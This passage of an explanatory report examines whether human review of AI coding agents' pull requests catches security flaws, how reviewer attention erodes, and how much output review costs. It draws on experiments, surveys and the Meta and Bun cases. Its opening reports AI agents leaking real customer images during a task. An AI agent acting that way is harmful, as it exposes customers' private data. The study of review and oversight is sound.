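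Here the agents themselves leaked the images, so AI was a more direct cause than at Bee Cheng Hiang, although someone must have given the agents access to real customer records and a public place to put the images. The number of leaked images doesn't show whether people had approved the accompanying changes. Approval may not have helped, because the code could be faultless and the images might already be public by the time a reviewer opened the pull request. Keeping real customer data away from the agents would have protected customers more reliably.

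Surveys suggest that lesser failures are common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. An outage isn't a data leak, though, and organisations may disagree about what counts as AI's fault. Amazon's dispute over its own outages was about whether AI was to blame.

### Why a shipped flaw may cost more now

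A flaw does no damage until someone finds it. Finding flaws has long taken skill and patience, which helped protect companies, but AI is making it easier.

According to Trent's summary of tracking by Google's threat intelligence group, organisations disclosed about 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and more than 10,700 in August. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google judged AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. In one case, attackers were exploiting an AI-discovered flaw in BeyondTrust software within four days of its disclosure. Trent considers confirmed attacks of this kind an early sign rather than an established trend.

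The October 2026 fixes to PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, show the same pressure on defenders. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that PHP's maintainers had issued urgent repairs for two critical flaws, which researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Once such a flaw is known, every website owner has to install the repair before an attacker, who may also be using AI, works out how to exploit it. Defenders seem to have had enough time in this case, and no mass attacks were reported in the following days.

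AI also increases the number of people who can carry out attacks. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how little skill one intruder needed. *Why data breaches are surging in Singapore* (Tham, 2026) reports an unprecedented run of breaches there in the month to mid-November and links it to AI speeding up attacks. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, cited by Veracode, found that software vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31%.

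Some of this matters less to a company whose source code is private. Researchers could search PHP's code because anyone can download it, whereas an attacker has to probe the payroll software from outside. But an attacker doesn't need the source code to exploit the flaw in the payslip button. Anyone with a manager's login can change the number in the address, and an agent can try thousands of numbers. Before releasing the button, the payroll company can have an agent try the same thing on a test copy, logged in as a manager who should see only one team's payslips.

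## How many flaws do human reviewers catch, and do they still read the code?

Human reviewers miss most security flaws unless somebody tells them to look for them. In an experiment that predates coding agents, reviewers without that instruction found one planted flaw 3% of the time and another 21%. Roughly half of the reviewers who got the instruction found each flaw. It is harder to tell whether reviewers still read agents' code closely. In open-source projects they have been leaving fewer comments per line of code, but a reviewer can read carefully without commenting.

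### Experiments with planted flaws

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review a code change online. Most worked as software engineers, and 65% reviewed code every day. The change was 160 lines of Java that let people register for a web service, and it contained two flaws. When the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

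Some participants received no instruction about security. The rest had to look for security flaws, and two groups of them also had a checklist.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| An instruction to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
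| The instruction and a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction roughly tripled the chance that reviewers would find the MD5 flaw and raised the chance of finding the logged password from almost nothing to just under half. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists made no statistically significant difference beyond the instruction, even though both included questions relevant to these flaws.

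Reviewers who missed the logged password mostly said they had overlooked the line or had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code. The one person who found it without an instruction worked at a bank that emails staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw more often lacked the knowledge to recognise it, which an instruction can't provide. One said they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

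Most pull requests don't come with an instruction to look for security problems, so everyday review probably resembles the first row of the table. The exact rates may differ in everyday review, because the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and more than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment never finished it. On the other hand, the participants had only one change to read, and the researchers had asked them to take it seriously.

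The flaw in the payslip button is somewhat different from both of these, because it is a missing permission check. A reviewer can spot MD5 by its name in the code. A missing check is probably harder to notice, at least for someone who doesn't already know which managers may see which payslips.

Braz and colleagues cite older experiments with similar results. Edmundson and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability by hand could take several reviewers. In an earlier experiment by Braz, many developers missed a common flaw, but a good number of them found it after learning that the code contained one, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it.

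### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code seems to make little difference to what they accept. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied the code's complexity and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a smaller experiment with 28 students, Tang and colleagues found that telling participants about the AI's involvement helped them check and repair some code, so the label may help with some tasks.

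Complexity is the more worrying factor because agents tend to produce large changes. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 60% said they saw oversized pull requests more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often.

Warnings may also be less effective when the bad advice comes from an AI. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on it. The participants were writing code, not reviewing it, but many reviewers now take guidance from AI too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of those who answered a question about using AI in review said it helped them understand the change or guided their reading. If the AI's explanation of the payslip button leaves out the missing check, the reviewer may be less likely to look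 for it.

None of these experiments measured how many reviewers found a security flaw planted in an agent's pull request. The 2022 results are still the better guide to detection rates, though they may apply less well to agents' changes, which are often longer than 160 lines.

Human reviewers object to a lot of AI-written code when they examine it. LeadDev reports that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written pull requests that had passed an automated test suite. Depending on the model, the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds. They were judging whether the code met their project's standards, so many of those rejections may have been unrelated to security. The models were also older, such as GPT-5.

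A year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large unnamed technology company found similar resistance in daily work. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked a merge and 1.39 times as many comments, according to LeadDev. The AI's code may have been worse, or the reviewers stricter with it, but either way they were reading at least some of the changes.

### What developers say about their own reading

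Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. This had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Over half said they had less patience and focus for review than before, and a similar share found reviewing more draining.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers on how they check agents' work. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce. Only 56% said they inspected the changed lines, while 63% said they compared the result with the requirements. Some developers at AI companies read even less of the code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

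Some reviewers may read fewer lines because they are paying more attention to design and intent. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted this way, partly because AI tools now deal with small faults. Such a reviewer might ask whether managers should be able to download payslips in bulk at all, a good question that a line-by-line reader could miss. But the fault in the button is in the code itself, so the same reviewer could overlook it.

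One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how people normally viewed their email. The team realised this only after merging it. In the survey, 27% of respondents said they encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time, which means they had noticed those errors.

### What the records in open repositories show

Public records don't show whether anyone read a pull request, so researchers have to decide what counts as a review, and their results differ widely.

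*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and about 16% showed human involvement. The study counted an approval without a comment as no review, but it counted a comment such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so some of the 16% may not have involved much reading.

In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the low figure. But about 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones.

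Bodkin and colleagues found far more human review in projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. They looked only at merged pull requests and counted any formal review by a person other than the author, which should include silent approvals. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use had such a review, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave equal weight to each contributor rather than each pull request.

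Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators" and assume they use automation, but selected them by volume, not by evidence of AI use. The share of these accounts' pull requests that a human reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%. A company that gives its developers many agents will have more accounts like these.

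Only 20–26% of pull requests from ordinary accounts had any human comment on a specific line of code, so most of those that people reviewed had none. By June 2026, the number of such comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled, rising by 183%. Multiplying the two changes suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spreading them over much more code. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups, but the result fits reviewers having a fixed amount of attention better than it fits reviewers no longer caring.

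In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual reviewers became more lenient. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30% to 37%, and the share that requested changes halved to 5.6%. (Most reviews only left comments.) Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and approvals of human-written ones in the same projects fell.

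Reviewers in the study approved more, but the reason could be habit, better code or both. Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting just as closely, and so kept commenting. But even a careful reviewer would have less to comment on if the code improved. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code got better.

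### Which pull requests get a reviewer's time?

Reviewers with too much to read choose what to read first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 practitioners how they choose among AI-written pull requests. Before starting a detailed review, 67% wanted the change to pass its automated tests, 57% wanted a clear description, and only 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The same 239 people were in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

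A vague, generic description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, cited by 65% of respondents. About half would put off a very large pull request that the author hadn't broken up, or one that changed the program's behaviour without adding tests. Only 8% said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such problems.

These conditions are sensible ways to save time, but the payslip button would meet the two most popular ones. Asking who will maintain the code is a better way to find out whether a human has thought about it, but fewer reviewers ask.

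The practitioners also said how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it passed its tests. For routine cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, at 52% and 20%. For login and security code, the shares were 8% and 5%. The researchers warn that these gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the questions about people's changes always came first and the AI version asked specifically about human explanation.

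If reviewers behave as they say, they save their scrutiny for risky code, whoever wrote it. That helps only when they recognise the risk, and they may miss it in a change such as a download button on an existing page, which looks more like a small feature than security code.

### Why attention fails

Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention since the 1940s. To find out why radar operators missed signals during long shifts, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

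Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to automated industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Randall summarises her argument, automation takes over the work that people do well and leaves them to monitor the automation, which they do badly. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on something where very little happens. Their skills also fade from lack of use, so they are least able to step in when the automation meets a problem it can't solve. A 2018 paper revisiting the subject is subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years".

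The point about skills applies directly to code review, because reviewers learn where features go wrong by building similar ones, and they get less of that practice if they only approve agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't.

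Writing code also requires an understanding that approving it doesn't. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that a programmer who doesn't understand a system will usually fail to change it. When an agent's change passes its tests, nothing stops a reviewer from approving it without understanding either the change or the system.

The comparison with radar is looser because code reviewers set their own pace, ask questions and can run the code. A difficult redesign may therefore hold their attention for hours. The research on watching dials is most relevant to reviewing a steady stream of small, similar changes that are nearly always fine.

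### One bad change in 20, or one in 500

Randall argues that "improving the model degrades the review." A reviewer who meets one bad change in 20 keeps finding faults, which is rewarding and keeps them alert, while a reviewer who meets one in 500 learns to expect that the next change will be clean. He has no measurements of code reviewers to support this, but it is a reasonable inference from the research on vigilance.

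Software can get better even as review gets worse, if fewer of the changes are bad. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 changes a week, which is Randall's example of a miserable workload. If one in 20 is bad, an alert reviewer who catches six of the ten bad changes lets four through. If one in 500 is bad, a reviewer who reads nothing lets through an average of 0.4 a week. To match that at the higher rate, the alert reviewer would have to catch 96% of the bad changes, and no group in the experiment by Braz and colleagues came close to that.

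But agents also increase the number of changes. If a company cuts its rate of bad changes from one in 20 to one in 500 but merges 25 times as many changes, it has as many bad changes as before, and its reviewers are now less likely to notice them. Anthropic's reported 45-fold rise in code per engineer suggests that such growth is possible, although lines of code aren't the same as changes.

The faults that remain at one in 500 are also likely to be harder to see, because agents and automated tests will have removed most of the obvious ones. The remaining faulty code will look right and pass its tests, as the payslip button plausibly could.

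At that rate, a company would struggle to measure how well its reviewers were doing. With 200 changes a week, it would have about 20 bad ones a year, and might never discover some of them. Twenty is too few to reliably tell a reviewer who catches half from one who catches a third.

### When approval becomes a formality

All of this supports an objection to keeping human review at all. Once reviewers stop reading the code, their approval still delays every change and gives the auditor a name, but nobody has checked the change. Randall thinks a person should stay accountable for changes, but he calls the assumption that people read them the weakest part of his argument. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless".

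Incentives make the problem worse because an approver gets blamed if a change fails and gets no credit if it works. Randall therefore expects the job of signing off to end up with whoever is least able to refuse it. Code authors also often want a quick approval. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee told Newman and colleagues. In their survey, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% felt it less often.

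An approval without a careful review could be worse than none if other people rely on it. The author may only half-check the agent's work because a reviewer will look at it, while the reviewer assumes that the author or the tests have dealt with security.

The evidence supports part of this objection. Uninstructed reviewers miss most planted flaws, and review comments have become sparser. But many merges were blocked at the company in LeadDev's report, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody reads the code. Supporters of human review have several proposals for making it more than a formality.

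Randall would reject any pull request above a size limit and make the agent split it. The experiment by Singh and colleagues gives this some support, since developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But splitting the work doesn't reduce the total amount to read, and it creates a stream of small, similar changes, in which reviewers' attention is most likely to fade.

**Limits on each reviewer's load.** In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people were more likely to find the logged password if they spent longer on the review, and less likely if they had longer interruptions. Randall would cap the number of reviews, never make reviewing anyone's whole job, and have reviewers keep building features in the same part of the system. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone has approved many changes in a row. A cap is useful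 only if the company accepts fewer merges, finds more reviewers or decides that some changes don't need review.

A company can also move work back to the code's author. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through an AI's review of their code before asking a colleague to look at it. Developers in their study rated this sort of shift among the most helpful strategies. But using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up, possibly because developers with the most to read were more likely to use it.

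The easiest improvement is probably to tell reviewers what to look for. In the 2022 experiment, one instruction to think about security helped reviewers far more than also giving them a checklist. Randall similarly argues that people are bad at finding whatever might be wrong with a change and better at answering a specific question about it. For the payslip button, the question could be whether a manager can use it to see another team's data.

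The participants in that experiment received the instruction once, for one review. If the same sentence appeared on every pull request, reviewers would probably stop noticing it. A question that appears only when a change touches customers' records is more likely to keep their attention.

**Checks on the reviewers.** Airport security managers put fake threats in luggage to see whether screeners notice, and Randall suggests that a software company could likewise plant faulty changes. This would make up for having too few real faults to measure how often reviewers catch them. It would also annoy engineers, and the company would need to be certain that a planted flaw could never reach production.

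Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding instead. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. The proposal is meant for laboratories that develop advanced AI and would be burdensome for payroll software, but a manager could borrow the idea by occasionally asking a reviewer to explain a change they approved last week.

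If two reviewers each have a 46% chance of finding the logged password and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 71%. In practice they would probably miss some of the same things, and each might rely on the other. Randall recommends giving them specific questions to ask each other, as airline crews do. Because using two reviewers takes so much time, Randall recommends it only where a mistake would be most serious.

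A human approval can be useful even if the reviewer rarely finds a flaw, because it makes someone answerable for the decision. In experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who expected to answer for a decision checked more and relied less on automation. Practitioners also seem to want someone to be answerable. For 29% of those in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

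The approval also means that a dishonest developer has to get a change past a colleague, though this deters less if the colleague is known to approve everything within a minute. If the reviewer has no time to read the change and no authority to refuse it, holding them accountable gives the company someone to blame but doesn't make its customers safer.

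## How much output does a company give up by keeping human review?

No published study seems to compare companies that keep human review with similar companies that drop it, so any figure is an estimate. The best records come from one unnamed software company. If it had kept its earlier standard of review, it would have given up between a quarter and a half of the pull requests it was producing by April 2026. The loss of useful software would probably have been smaller, because some of those pull requests were worth little.

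### Two simple calculations

As a hypothetical example, suppose a typical change at the payroll company takes two days to release, one for writing and one for review. If agents make the writing five times as fast and review still takes a day, the change takes 1.2 days, so the whole process is only 1.67 times as fast. If agents wrote the code instantly, the process would still be only twice as fast.

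That calculation leaves out the delays that arise because changes share the same reviewers. Suppose the payroll company's reviewers can clear an average of ten changes a day, and new changes arrive at random. In the simplest model of such a queue, a change spends an average of 1/(daily capacity − daily arrivals) days waiting and under review.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time in review |
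|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 5 arrivals a day to 9.5 almost doubles the work but makes the average change take ten times as long. A company could therefore use agents for months without noticing much delay, then see review times rise sharply after a small further increase in arrivals. In the model, reviewers work at the same speed however long the queue gets, but real reviewers can speed up, sometimes by reading less.

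Human review can delay changes without reducing output, because while one change waits, its author can set an agent to work on the next. If every review takes two days but reviewers keep pace, the company releases as many changes as it writes, only two days later. It loses output when reviewers can't keep pace or when waiting creates extra work, for example if developers have to keep returning to changes they have half forgotten.

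Once reviewers can't keep up, writing code faster doesn't increase a company's output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains this with Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, under which speeding up one step doesn't raise the output of the whole process if another step is the bottleneck. Monperrus expects this wherever people still have to approve agents' work. Airwallex kept reviewing every change while its agents' output grew to thousands of small changes a month, so it evidently had plenty of room before review became the bottleneck.

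### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

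The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. Of the 564 developers in this comparison, 113 never adopted the tools.

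On this basis, their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and took about nine months to double. Two stricter methods estimated average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers reasonably argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of AI's contribution remains uncertain.

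The effect on reviewers is clearer. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, presumably because more people contributed code and each contributed more. The number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The company coped by changing the kind of review that pull requests got.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
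|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A silent approval only | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers in open-source projects also spread their comments over more code.

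AI-written changes also took longer to review and merge. He and colleagues compared them with other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written changes waited about 15% longer for their first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to the merge. They drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more questions but didn't require more rework. The company itself labelled which changes AI had written, and those changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. But by the end of the period the company was letting some changes skip human review, which probably makes the measured delay too small.

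Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold was 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Over the same period, the figure for all changes rose and then fell back. The company recovered its speed by giving fewer changes a careful review, while careful reviews stayed slow.

Each developer made more reverts, but reverts rose more slowly than pull requests, so their share fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, once He et al. allowed for how busy they were. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about the safety of customers' data, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices the fault, and a fault that lets one manager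 download another team's payslips may go unnoticed. The researchers had no records of incidents or leaks.

The study has other limits. It covers one company, which was keen on AI and spent freely on it, so the researchers treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. They also knew managers were counting pull requests, which gave them a reason to split their work into smaller ones. They don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

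Lost output is hard to estimate mainly because the company relaxed human review while its developers were learning to use AI. No one can tell from its records how much of the growth depended on relaxing review.

### What the old standard would have cost

The company's figures still allow a rough estimate. If each reviewer had handled only as many pull requests as before, 1.5 times as many reviewers could have handled 1.5 times the earlier volume, instead of the actual 3.1 times. The company would then have produced about half as many pull requests in April 2026 as it did.

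This assumes that reviewers were already handling as many changes as they could, that every change takes the same effort to review, and that the company couldn't have found more reviewers. The first assumption is doubtful, because the reviewers did take on more. People reviewed 89% of pull requests at the original volume and 68% when the volume was 3.1 times as large, so the number with a human review rose to about 2.4 times its original level. By the same calculation, the number of reviews with a comment rose to about 1.7 times its original level. If those increases were the most the reviewers could manage, the company could have kept its old shares of reviewed changes by giving up the following amounts of output.

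| What the company keeps | Possible growth in volume | Share of April 2026 volume given up |
|---|---|---|
| The old number of pull requests per reviewer | 1.5 times | About 52% |
| The old share with a commented human review | 1.7 times | About 46% |
| The old share with any human review | 2.4 times | About 24% |

The last row shows the smallest loss of output because it counts silent approvals, some of which take seconds. A company that only needs a name on each change for its auditor therefore gives up much less output than one that wants people to read the code, but it also benefits much less from review. The percentages in all three rows are rounded, and a difference of ten points either way wouldn't be surprising.

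The estimates probably overstate the loss, because they take reviewers' time as fixed. Developers who no longer type much code can spend more of the week reviewing it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the median developer spent 6–10 hours a week on review. Suppose the payroll company's developers spend 8 hours a week reviewing and 32 on everything else, and agents multiply what they produce in those 32 hours. If the company insists that every change gets as much human review as before, developers have to move some of their time from producing code to reviewing it. Here is where they would end up:

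| Agents multiply output per hour by | Output if review stays at 8 hours a week | Output if every change gets the old review | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 1.7 times | 17% |
| 5 | 5 times | 2.8 times | 44% |
| 10 | 10 times | 3.6 times | 64% |

With agents that double output, the rule makes the company give up about a sixth of what it could otherwise produce. With much faster agents, the company gives up most of its potential output. Output can never exceed five times the original level, because at that point developers would be reviewing for all 40 hours. That limit is far below Anthropic's reported 45-fold increase in code per engineer.

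The illustration treats everything except review as work that agents can speed up, although they can't do much about meetings. It also assumes that people can review as carefully for 13 or 22 hours a week as they did for 8, and the research on attention gives good reason to doubt that.

Pull requests at the company got longer, so reviewers would have had more to read even if the number per reviewer had stayed the same. Keeping the old standard would therefore reduce output by more than the estimates suggest. AI help with reviewing would make the loss smaller. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. But those who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up, so the time saved on each review may be small compared with the growth in volume.

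A company can also avoid the loss by paying for more reviewers. With 3.1 times the volume to review, the unnamed company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had to keep the load on each at its old level. The added reviewers would need to know its systems, and engineers who do are already in demand for other work.

### Other figures on review delay

In Newman and colleagues' study, 56% of developers said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. For 28%, reviewing affected their other duties at least half the time. One interviewee said developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?"

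*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) examined 50 documents in which companies, open-source maintainers and others discussed how AI agents were straining the pull request process. The most common complaint, found in 35 of them, was a shortage of reviewers' time. However, 22 of the 50 documents came from vendors, who often sell products meant to fix the problem. The paper also cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026.

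The largest measured delays also come from a vendor's data. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers at companies that buy the vendor's analytics software. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
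| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

At face value, median review time became more than five times as long, while merges per developer rose only 16%. Faros AI thinks slow reviews are holding merges back. If so, the loss of output would be very large, but AI may instead have raised these teams' output less than they hoped.

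The review times also come from task-tracking tools, so a finished task that somebody forgot to move out of the "in review" column would count as a long review. Faros AI published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, so its report leaves out anything that stayed the same.

The rise in merges without review is a relative increase, so it could mean going from 10% of pull requests to 13%. Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review changes inside their conversations with an agent, which leaves no record on the pull request. The figure could therefore keep rising even if people looked at every change.

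Two other vendors report similar trouble in less detail. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains survey in which teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slows their reviews. LinearB, which like Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams for its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026). According to Lines's summary in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, AI-assisted pull requests merged at less than half the rate of human-written ones.

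At the unnamed company, by contrast, AI-written pull requests were as likely to merge as others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public repositories merged slightly faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Another likely reason is that many agent-written pull requests in open-source projects have no recorded human review. AI-written code doesn't have to wait longer than other code unless a project requires careful review and has too few reviewers to provide it.

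### A comparison inside Meta

The closest thing to a direct comparison of changes with and without human review comes from Meta. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and that the changes people merged were about twice as long, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

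Meta responded with RADAR, a system that automatically reviews low-risk changes, merges those that pass its checks, and sends the rest to people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Their median review time, including the wait for review to start, was 35% shorter than that of changes reviewed by people.

The paper also reports that the median time from submitting a change to closing it fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than the others, or about 4.3 times as long. The paper gives no times in hours, so readers can't check this, and the 330% figure is hard to reconcile with the modest 35%.

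Neither figure measures how much human review slows an otherwise identical change. RADAR handles the easy changes, and a colleague might have approved many of those quickly. But easy changes might also have waited while reviewers dealt with urgent ones, in which case the saving would be larger than it looks. Adams and colleagues call their results observational and say that other parts of the system were changing as RADAR expanded. They measured time and did not measure whether Meta ended up with more useful software.

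A company with enough code changes could run a better test by randomly choosing which low-risk changes need human approval. The difference in waiting time between the two groups would be a fair measure of the delay that approval adds. To measure lost output, the company would have to randomly assign whole teams to work with or without the approval requirement, because developers who wait less on one change may start the next one sooner.

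### Reading Bun line by line

The cost of human review looks very different on a project where agents write a whole program at once. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the work took 11 days, and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to do it by hand. (He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.)

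At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. According to CMCrossroads, an older study by SmartBear, which sells code review tools, concluded that people should review code no faster than about 400–500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need more than three hours to review what the agents wrote in one minute.

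Reading 535,000 lines at that speed would take about 1,340 hours. One person doing nothing else would need about eight months, or 16 months at a more realistic four hours a day. Ten people reading four hours a day would need nearly seven weeks. These figures are too low, because the pull request added more than a million lines. The ten reviewers would need about twelve and a half weeks to read a million lines.

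Saoud Khalifah, who runs Ciphero, a startup that sells AI verification, says in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* that people would need weeks to review the thousands of lines agents tend to change, so "you just negated the productivity gain". For Bun, review would have reduced the gain but not negated it. Reading every line would have turned 11 days into about three months, which is still much less than a year. It would have taken about 2,500 hours, compared with the several thousand hours a small team works in a year.

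Sumner had two other instances of Claude review each piece of code instead of having people read every line. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. In one case they caught plausible-looking code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also had an existing set of tests, with about a million checks, that worked the same way whichever language Bun was written in. He read the translation rules himself and watched the agents' output for problems. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

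According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, AI agents translated Bun's code to Rust in about two days. Most of the remaining time went on getting the new code to compile and pass the tests. Even without human reviewers, checking and repairing the code took several times as long as writing it, so removing human review doesn't let a company release code as fast as agents write it.

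Bun was also unusually well suited to skipping line-by-line review. It was a translation, so the correct behavior was whatever the old program did, and tests could compare the two. The payslip button has no older version to copy, and its tests left out the case that mattered. A company that reads every line therefore loses the most time on mechanical projects like Bun's, where tests can do much of the checking, and comparatively little on a button of a few dozen lines.

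### Pull requests are not value

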